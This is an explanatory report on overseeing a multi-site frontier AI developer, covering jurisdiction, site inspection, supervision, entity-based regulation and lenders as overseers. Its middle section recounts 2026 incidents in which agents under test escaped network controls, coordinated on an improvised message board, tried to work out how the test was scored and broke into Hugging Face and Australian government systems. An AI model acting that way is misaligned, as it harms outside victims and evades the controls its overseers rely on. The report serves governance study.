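# Who should oversee a frontier AI developer that operates across several sites and jurisdictions

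## What is overseen and what an overseer needs

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. To train a model, the company runs one very large computation on thousands of specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that the company then runs on more chips to answer its users. Governments and developers worry that such models might cause serious harm or help others to cause it, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Much of that harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the company and may live in another country.

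An overseer is any outside person or body that checks on the company. It can be a regulator, a trustee, a bank that lends to the developer, or a tester who works on site. Overseers differ widely in what they can find out and what they can do about it. Choosing between them would be hard even for a company with a single site, and it is harder for a frontier developer that operates across several sites and jurisdictions.

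### One developer on the map

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest of them to locate because in October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

Anthropic is a Delaware company, according to the investment site inter.capital. It is a public benefit corporation, which CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* explains has a legal duty to balance its investors' profit against the benefit of humanity. It is based in San Francisco, though Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the address it gives for its "principal executive offices" is a downtown mail drop. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that the company also planned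 to offer them to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of Europe.

About 5,300 people worked for Anthropic at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and not all of them were in California. A year earlier, the company already had offices in London, Dublin and Zurich and was about to add Paris and Munich. It planned to do every kind of work in Europe, including research, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. Komo, an online directory, also lists New York, Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru and Sydney, but a directory is weak evidence and the list may be wrong about a city or two.

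The computing happens elsewhere, mostly in buildings that other companies run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it, and since May 2026 Anthropic has also signed for SpaceX's machines, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which cites the prospectus. Under a newer scheme, Anthropic Direct, outside partners provide the land and power and run the data centre, and Anthropic leases the capacity. Mint puts the long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and lenders finance part of the construction. Most of these data centres are in the United States. Anthropic is expanding abroad, partly to depend less on one country, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

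Part of Anthropic's work happens at sites its employees need never enter, because outside firms test its models in their own computing environments. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic has since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with lasting, employee-like access. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company will admit these evaluators even if other developers do not, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

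Anthropic's users are nearly everywhere. Almost 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to the company's own figure, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

### Five grounds for claiming authority

A government needs some tie to a company before it can give the company orders. The five main ties are incorporation, establishment, a physical site, sales, and harm on the government's territory.

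Incorporation gives Delaware extensive authority over how Anthropic governs itself, meaning who elects the directors and what duties they owe to whom. Delaware's courts judge directors, but they do not examine models. Establishment means a lasting presence with staff, above all a headquarters, and it gives California a claim to oversee Anthropic. Britain and Ireland have weaker claims on the same ground, since an office in London or Dublin has staff whom officials can question and records that a court can order the company to produce.

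A physical site is subject to the authorities that regulate land, water and electricity. Raimonde reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that some American states have pushed for moratoriums on new data centres. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Authorities like these can delay construction, but an official who handles a grid connection learns only how much electricity the data centre will draw and nothing about the model it runs.

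A country that has a developer's customers but none of its sites can base its oversight on sales. Anthropic, for example, announced that it would not sell shares in any jurisdiction where the sale would be unlawful before registration there, according to The Payper's *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. A government can likewise bar a developer from offering a model in its market until the developer meets its conditions. The strength of that threat depends on the size of the market. It also comes after the model has been trained, which is late unless the conditions cover how the company trained it.

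Harm comes later still. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital's country can prosecute or hear a lawsuit, wherever the developer is based. But collecting money from a company with no assets there usually requires help from the courts of its home jurisdiction, meaning the place where it is incorporated or run from. Anthropic's home jurisdictions are Delaware and California, with the federal government above both. Every other place where it has a site or offers its models is a host jurisdiction. Bank regulators have long divided their work between home and host jurisdictions.

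### What an inspector at one site misses

The familiar way to oversee a dangerous industry is to station an inspector at the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at the country's nuclear power stations. On-site inspection suits a reactor because it stays in one place and any damage it causes starts there.

Model weights are a file that the company can copy to another building without moving any machines, and a researcher in Zurich can start a job on chips in the United States. UA.News reported that Anthropic has written its own software to distribute work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Choosing which data hall runs a job is therefore a routine decision that the company can change. Developers can also split one training run between several sites. An inspector in any one hall would see racks of chips at full load and could not easily tell whether they were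 training a new model or answering customers. A run may last weeks or months, according to a summary of the prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a one-day visit would cover only a small part of it.

The decision that matters most to outsiders is whether to release the model. A few managers make it at headquarters, not in a data hall, after reviewing test results. They also decide there whether the company's own staff and software can use a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

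Site visits are still useful. Somebody has to check that the weights are protected from theft, and a data hall's electricity use can reveal a training run that the company failed to declare. But an overseer with access to every site except headquarters would know surprisingly little about the developer.

### Audit and supervision

An audit checks past conduct against a stated standard and ends in a report. An auditor might take the safety policy a developer published in January, review the models it released afterwards, and record where the company followed the policy and where it did not. This is useful, but the auditor has no say over the next release, and if the policy left out a danger, the audit probably will too.

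In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision, by which he means the right to get information from inside the company without opening a formal investigation, and the discretion to decide what to do about it. He bases this on banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes. For AI, he would begin with a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would first file regular reports, and supervisors would then ask about particular systems and sit in on internal meetings. At the start, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another, but if they found a serious risk, they could delay a release,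 demand modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

Supervision has the greatest advantage over an audit for models that the company uses internally. Wills points out that supervisors could learn of new capabilities before the public does, and could watch how developers use their own tools. Internal use is already extensive at Anthropic, where Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to prospectus figures in Mint.

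Wills argues largely by analogy with aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection, where officials supervise companies that know more than they do. But nuclear engineers and bankers have fairly settled ways to measure danger, and nobody yet has an agreed measure for a frontier model. Supervisors therefore need more discretion, since there is no good rule to write down, but it is also harder to spot when they use it badly. Wills concedes much of this. The drawbacks he lists include arbitrary decisions, companies unsure how to comply, supervisors who block useful products, and a government office whose store of company secrets would attract hackers.

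He has public servants in mind, but others can also have both inside information and the right to act on it. A loan contract can give both to a lender, and a company's own charter can give both to a trustee.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A supervisor also needs to know what it is supervising. Early American proposals defined this by model. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and an amendment narrowed this to those whose training computation cost at least $100 million.

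Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why a threshold based on training compute soon becomes outdated. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains largely to reinforcement learning and longer "thinking" about each question rather than to a much bigger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have stayed under the Californian threshold, but it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also unclear whether the count should include the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or how to count a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Two states could decide these questions differently, and the law would then cover a model in one state but not in the other.

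Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an alternative that starts from the company. A statute would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeded a set threshold. It would cover the developer's activities as a whole, including matters that are not properties of any model, such as how the company guards its algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. They would keep some rules about models and uses, in a lesser role.

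Attaching the duties to the company has a large practical advantage when the company has many sites. If Anthropic moves a training run from Amazon's chips to Google's, or from one state to another, its duties to its supervisor stay the same, and nobody has to establish which data hall the run took place in.

The proposal leaves open which government should supervise Anthropic. The company would meet a spending threshold whether it was enacted in Paris or Sacramento, so several authorities could end up supervising the whole company at once, with different demands. Separate businesses run Anthropic's data centres and test its models, and a supervisor of Anthropic can reach them only through the company's contracts unless the statute names them. A spending threshold would also miss a small team that trained a dangerous model cheaply, so some rule about models still looks necessary.

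### Five questions for any overseer

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop lie in different hands. Developers build and decide, evaluators look and warn, investors put a price on risk or more often on speed, and governments regulate inside their borders. They want every developer to tell the public who outside it checks its decisions, what those people see, whether they are independent and what they can do when they disagree. Reach and answerability belong on the same list. That makes five questions, which fit a lender as well as a ministry:

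1. What can the overseer see? It may have only published documents, or it may have internal test results and a seat in the meeting. Timing counts as much as depth, since a full file that arrives after release cannot change the release.
2. What can it stop? Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop that nobody has ever used or tested as a mere claim. This is strict, because a credible threat may make use unnecessary, but they accept a drill under independent observation.
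3. Who pays and appoints it?
4. How far does its power reach: one building, one country, or the company wherever it works?
5. To whom does it answer? Somebody should be able to demand its reasons and correct or replace it. Otherwise the public has exchanged one unchecked power for another.

The energy regulator that issues grid orders is a quick test case. It can see electricity demand and change the terms on which a data centre connects, but its authority is limited to the American grid. The president appoints its commissioners with the Senate's consent, the industries it regulates cover its costs through fees, and federal courts can overturn its decisions. It does rather well on these last points but is of almost no use for judging a model.

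The third question is meant to reveal conflicts of interest. An overseer has one when it holds a stake that gives it a reason to depart from what its task requires. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, compete with it, sell it computing power and resell Claude, as Hindustan Times reported. Suppose a government asked Amazon to report any dangerous training run on its chips. Amazon would have a reason to keep quiet, because a halt would reduce its revenue and hurt its investment. It would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a halt might help its own models.

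Capture is an overseer's drift towards serving the company it oversees, and it can happen to an official who began with no stake in the company. An inspector who spends three years in a developer's meetings may come to like the engineers, adopt their sense of which risks are silly, and learn that the company pays several times a government salary. She can start letting things pass without ever taking a bribe. Wills regards the pay gap as a particular danger in AI. Supervision is more prone to capture than audit because it depends on closeness and leaves so much to judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant for this reason, although each newcomer then has to learn the plant from the beginning.

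## The test agents that reached other organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the computer systems of outside organisations. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and visiting websites without a person approving each step. The break-ins are the best evidence so far of what outsiders can find out and what they can stop when something goes wrong inside a frontier developer.

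### The break-ins

The largest attack hit Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. When it admitted its part in the attack, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left out some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability. On 198 of the test's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents that were stuck got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and went looking for solutions. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

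About three weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending had broken into an Australian government website. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it got into a portal where another agency, Services Australia, publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In all, the company's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

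Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic discovered the four break-ins by Claude models only after OpenAI's disclosure, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests went back to April, so the earliest break-in may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

### Who knew, and when

The dates for the two OpenAI cases come mostly from the company itself and from the Australian documents.

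| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 July | 19 June (18 June in the United States) |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July; made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim knew | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September; staff saw it on 11 September |
| Authorities knew | Unclear for US agencies | Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September; prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute on 19 September |
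| Public knew | The attack on 16 July; OpenAI's part in it on 21 July | Late September |

Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the attack before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. Odd activity on OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm there on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so and that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

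OpenAI took nine days to discover the break-in, and it had been missing warnings for much longer. In late May an internal team saw an agent breaking the rules by reaching the internet and using a message board that agents had improvised to communicate with one another. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board. They fixed the problems they knew about and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

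The Medicare case took far longer to come out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) puts the break-in on 18 June and OpenAI's email on 10 September, 84 days later. But the first date is in American time and the second is in Australian time, so the delay was 83 days in Australian time.

For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs, and then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. If a law had required a report within two days of discovery, the Australian government would have learned of the break-in in mid-August, still eight weeks after it happened. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Services Australia, could have shortened those eight weeks.

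The Australian government then added further delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline that evening. The AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists in this kind of problem, did not hear about it until the ninth day. By then, a minister's adviser had suggested bringing the institute in, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

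OpenAI was much quicker the next time, telling the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By then it was monitoring its models in real time during tests and had just had several weeks of bad publicity, so it is hard to know which led to the quicker disclosure.

### The reviewers OpenAI invited

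OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research studies how to control a model even if its makers cannot trust it. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done.

METR and Redwood published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report, according to Fortune (2026). METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's servers alone, so OpenAI's decision to give outsiders access was valuable.

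OpenAI also limited the review by asking METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the sighting in late May, the incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July, the alarm on 19 July or the Medicare break-in. The reviewers could study the agents closely, but their assignment excluded most of the decisions made by the people in charge of the agents. A regulator investigating the company would probably have started with those people.

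### Who had legal powers

Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it was still unclear whether the company had contacted the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity, and the FBI declined to comment, according to The National (2026).

Two federal inquiries are known. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating several AI developers. The FTC investigation reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure, so it is only partly a response to the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over Hugging Face in September. A company may refuse a request in a senator's letter, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

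The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, has sent both companies requests for information, but lawyers disagree about whether the act covers internal tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

| Who responded | Legal basis | What it could demand | Could it stop anything? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | Agreement with OpenAI | Only what OpenAI agreed to show | No | Joint report, 26 August |
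| Federal Trade Commission | US law against unfair or deceptive business practices | Documents and testimony | An unlawful practice, after legal proceedings | Investigation confirmed; no public finding known |
| US Senate inquiry | Congress's power to investigate | Documents and witnesses, if a committee issues a subpoena | No | Inquiry opened; no public finding known |
| Australia's parliamentary inquiries | Parliament's power to inquire | People and papers inside Australia | No | Apology and testimony from OpenAI, 6 October |
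| EU AI Office | AI Act | Information and documents | Sales of a model in the EU; its power over internal tests is disputed | More questions sent on 6 November |

The FTC and the AI Office have the strongest powers in the table, but both are slow. An FTC case can last years, while the agents were inside Hugging Face for days. A threat to keep a model off the European market also has little force if OpenAI never meant to release the model, as was the case with the research model that drove the attack.

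### What Australia could and could not compel

Two committees of the Australian parliament took up the Medicare breach. A Senate committee led by Sarah Hanson-Young was already studying how AI and data centres affect communities, water and energy. It asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Neither did, and both companies blamed the late invitation. The committee cannot compel executives who are outside Australia to appear, according to *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. It could in principle have summoned OpenAI's staff in Australia, but the company's security team works in San Francisco.

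The other committee, the Joint Select Committee on AI, can inquire into whether existing laws are adequate and make recommendations to parliament, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and opened his evidence on 6 October with an apology. He told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why nobody had gone straight to a minister, he said that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

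The committee got these useful admissions without having any power over OpenAI. The company came because Australia is a market and a possible place to build data centres, and because it wanted to repair its relations with the government. A country with less to offer might have received only a written statement.

The government also had a conflict of interest in investigating the breach, because it was the victim. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. An agency has good reasons to fix a flaw before announcing it, but it also has an interest in avoiding embarrassment. The same conflict affected the "rapid review" that the government commissioned in September. Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute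 all helped to run it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so they were partly reviewing themselves. The deputy prime minister said the report showed that Australia's cybersecurity agencies were among the best in the world. Outsiders cannot check that claim because the government has not published the report.

The Australian government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another proposed making it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent harm by a model if the developer had not taken reasonable steps. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for late reports or for refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's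 Medicare breach*, but the legislation will not reach parliament until 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting the recommendations did not create a reporting duty or set a start date. The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation and say nobody has formally reported a crime to them.

### Was anyone in charge?

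Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may be under no one's control, since outsiders can warn most developers but cannot stop them. Much of what happened in 2026 supports this. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July without asking anyone outside the company, and there is no sign that any body in the table ordered it to halt a test or a training run. The only outsiders who stopped anything were the victims, who could act only on their own machines. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and Services Australia took its portal offline 88 days after the break-in.

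Still, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, so "no one" is too strong. After the attack it locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Before the attack, the people who could have stopped the tests lacked the information that would have made them do so. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the rules in July were presumably not clear enough.

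On a more hopeful view, several weak overseers together did the work of a stronger one. Hugging Face made the attack public, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. METR and Redwood described how the agents had cooperated. The committee in Sydney got OpenAI's explanation on the record, and a request from another senator, Fatima Payman, produced the emails that show where the Australian government lost time. It is hard to think of one body that would have found out all of this.

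Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, and the public knew of its role ten days after the break-in. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had noticed nothing, so disclosure depended on OpenAI's willingness to search its records and then write to the agency. The Hugging Face attack was easier to notice partly because it involved hundreds of agents rather than one. In both cases, the outside overseers became useful only after somebody had told them where to look.

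They could not easily have done the search themselves. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 chips and its own models to read it. A regulator with a legal right to those records would need similar computing power to read them, or would have to trust the company's search and check samples.

No authority seems to have a full account of the incidents either. OpenAI has individually notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The European Commission learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, and in November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how many had happened in Europe.

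## Lenders: the loans behind Anthropic's computing sites

Banks and investment funds are financing much of the computing equipment that Anthropic uses. A lender can withhold its money until it gets the information it wants, whereas the Australian senators could only invite Anthropic's chief executive to appear. This makes lenders plausible overseers, at least in theory.

### How a lender watches a borrower

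A lender does most of its checking before it lends. During due diligence, its staff, lawyers and consultants read the borrower's accounts and contracts, estimate the borrower's future income and look for anything that might prevent repayment. If they dislike what they find, the lender can charge more interest, ask for more collateral or refuse the loan.

The lender then writes covenants into the loan contract. These are promises that give the lender rights, such as early repayment, if the borrower breaks them. A covenant may require the borrower to insure its buildings, forbid it to take on more debt, or set a financial minimum. In March 2026, for example, the data centre developer TeraWulf took out a $500 million loan for a site in Hawesville, Kentucky, which it later leased to Anthropic. TeraWulf's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) discloses a covenant to keep at least $100 million in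 liquidity, meaning cash or the means to raise it quickly.

After that, the borrower sends regular reports, usually quarterly accounts and a signed statement that it has kept its covenants. The lender may also have a right to visit the site. If it pays out the loan in stages, it can check the conditions again before each payment.

Most large equipment loans are backed by collateral, which is property the lender can sell if the borrower fails to repay. Chips make awkward collateral because they lose value when better ones appear.

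A borrower is in default if it misses a payment or breaks an important covenant and does not fix the problem in time. The lender can then stop lending more money, demand the whole loan back at once and seize the collateral. Lenders rarely go that far and usually waive the breach in return for a fee, higher interest or tighter covenants. A borrower that wants to leave its lender can also end the loan and its covenants by repaying early with money from elsewhere, though some contracts charge a penalty for early repayment.

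### Who borrows the money

Anthropic borrows some money itself. In May 2025, seven banks gave it a five-year revolving credit line of $2.5 billion, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*. The credit line works much like an overdraft. The company was later about to expand it to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, a brief summary of a Bloomberg report.

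Other companies take out the much larger loans for the chips and buildings Anthropic uses. In June 2026, the chip designer Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a financing platform for AI computing. Its first deal, of $35 billion, was to give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of capacity at sites run with the data centre company Fluidstack, according to Apollo (2026). A special purpose vehicle, which is a company created for this deal, borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders. An Apollo subsidiary put in $800 million and owns the vehicle, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

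Lenders accepted different amounts of risk. Banks bought about $6 billion of the debt at one percentage point above US Treasuries, and other investors bought $24 billion at 5.75 per cent, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*. Broadcom protects both groups if Anthropic fails to pay. The last $4.5 billion lacks this protection and pays 8.5 per cent. Broadcom could have to pay up to $29 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold.

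A second deal followed in October, worth $63 billion according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Another new vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which the vehicle must repay before the rest, and Broadcom has promised to support the value of the chips that secure it.

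In Norway, the borrower is Volta, a company founded in early 2026 that rents out computing power. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $10 billion of capacity over six years at a data centre in Tydal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. Volta has $5 billion of debt, of which it will spend $3.7 billion on about 36,000 Nvidia chips. The other $1.3 billion will go to Bitdeer, the Bitcoin miner that owns the infrastructure, for the use of the data centre.

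| Loan | Borrower | Who covers Anthropic's payments if it defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line, $2.5 billion (2025) | Anthropic | Nobody known |
| Broadcom platform, $35 billion (June 2026) | Vehicle owned by an Apollo subsidiary | Broadcom, up to $29 billion |
| Second chip deal, $63 billion (October 2026) | New special purpose vehicle | Broadcom supports the value of the chips |
| Tydal, Norway, $5 billion (October 2026) | Volta | Nobody known |
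| Hawesville, Kentucky, $500 million (March 2026) | TeraWulf | Google, since November |

The borrower's identity matters because a covenant binds whoever signs it. The special purpose vehicle can promise to insure its chips and pass on the rent, but it can't promise that Anthropic will test a model before release, because the lease is its only control over Anthropic. Lenders who wanted a say in how Anthropic uses the chips would have to put their conditions in that lease or sign a separate agreement with Anthropic.

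### What the lenders check

The lenders' main concerns are whether the chips will arrive and work, how fast they will lose value, and whether Anthropic or its guarantor can pay the rent. The advisers on the June deal reflect these concerns. Apollo lists banks, the accountants PwC and law firms, including Milbank for the investors, but nobody who tests AI models.

No loan term disclosed in the companies' announcements and filings, or in press reports, concerns AI safety. Most of the full contracts are private, so one could contain such a term. But a borrower with a safety covenant would have had good reason to advertise it in 2026, when governments were asking Anthropic about its break-ins.

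Lenders did become more cautious that autumn, for financial reasons. Banks that arrange a loan usually promise to provide all the money if other investors do not. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs made this promise for only $1.3 billion of Volta's debt, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, Goldman Curb Exposure on $5 Billion Volta AI Loan Sale*. They then had to sell the debt at 95 cents on the dollar with a yield above 11 per cent, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors*. Buyers will also receive a penalty payment if the debt is repaid early, and the interest rate will change if Volta obtains certain credit ratings. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took the terms as a sign that lenders were nervous. According to Fakti.bg, Blackstone was to receive more than 10 per cent on about $9 billion of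 riskier debt in the second Broadcom deal, when companies with similar credit usually paid about 7 per cent.

By November, Anthropic's promise to pay was apparently not enough for the lenders to the Kentucky site either. Anthropic's lease there should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion over 20 years, according to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, agreed to guarantee the rent so that TeraWulf could borrow against it. Under an unusual condition described in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026), Google cannot withdraw its guarantee from a lease during the first six years as long as its own chips in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment.

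So the financing of a data centre can already depend on what runs inside it. Google's condition protects a chip supplier, but a similar clause could concern safety tests. The higher interest rates, by contrast, make computing more expensive for developers regardless of how careful they are.

### The case for lenders

Lenders can easily set conditions across borders through loan contracts. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, both American banks, could have required Volta to admit safety inspectors at Tydal without a new Norwegian law or a treaty. A group of lenders could put the same covenant into contracts in Kentucky and Norway, whereas a government would have to persuade other governments to copy its rules.

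Lenders can also withhold money before anything has gone wrong. The June deal pays out over several years, so they could refuse the next payment until an outside evaluator confirmed that Anthropic had completed certain tests. A court order or a fine would probably come much later. But Apollo advertised the money as "committed, certain capital". Anthropic needs to know that the chips will arrive, and any condition that a lender can interpret freely makes this less certain.

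The third advantage is access to confidential plans. Banks that lend directly to a company usually see its unpublished forecasts, and the seven banks behind Anthropic's credit line may well have seen when it expected to release new models. Lenders to the special purpose vehicles seem to get less information. The Paypers, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reports that investors in the June deal got no early look at Anthropic's finances before its public offering. Yet the vehicles' lenders have far more money at stake, since the two Broadcom deals total $98 billion, almost forty times the original credit line.

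Even a well-informed lender would see only part of Anthropic's work. A covenant on the chips in Tydal would not cover a training run that the company moved to Kentucky. The banks that provide its credit line could ask for a covenant covering the whole company, but Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in the spring of 2026 and could probably do without the banks' credit.

### A loan in numbers

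Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argues that long leases and debts make it harder to slow down, because a slowdown could interrupt repayments. A lender might therefore oppose a pause that would benefit everyone else.

Suppose a lender has made a $1 billion loan against chips that a developer rents. If the developer stops paying, the lender expects to recover 60 per cent of its money, so a default costs it $400 million. The developer is considering pausing training and releases, which would reduce its income and raise the risk of default from 4 to 7 per cent. The pause would also reduce the chance that a model does $50 billion of harm to other people from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The lender expects the developer to default in half of the cases where such harm occurs.

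| Effect of the pause | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lender loses more from ordinary defaults | 3% × $400 million | −$12 million |
| Lender loses less from defaults after a disaster | 0.5% × 50% × $400 million | +$1 million |
| Other people suffer less harm | 0.5% × $50 billion | +$250 million |

The pause is worth $250 million to other people and costs the lender a net $11 million. A lender that cares only about its own money would try to prevent the pause.

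Making the developer pay for all the harm would hardly change this. Even if every disaster led to a default, the pause would save the lender only $2 million, because the lender can never lose more than the loan. Under the original assumptions, the pause would have to cut the chance of a disaster by six percentage points for the lender to break even. A cut that large would prevent $3 billion of expected harm to others.

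A lender could still gain from cheap precautions. If better monitoring halved the same danger and raised the risk of default by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would cost the lender $0.4 million and save it $1 million. A lender might insist on such monitoring, or on better protection against theft of the weights, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether to halt a profitable model.

The guarantees give a senior lender even less reason to watch the developer. If Broadcom fully protects the loan, the lender loses little whether the developer pauses or causes a disaster. Much of the risk passes to Broadcom, which makes its money by selling more chips.

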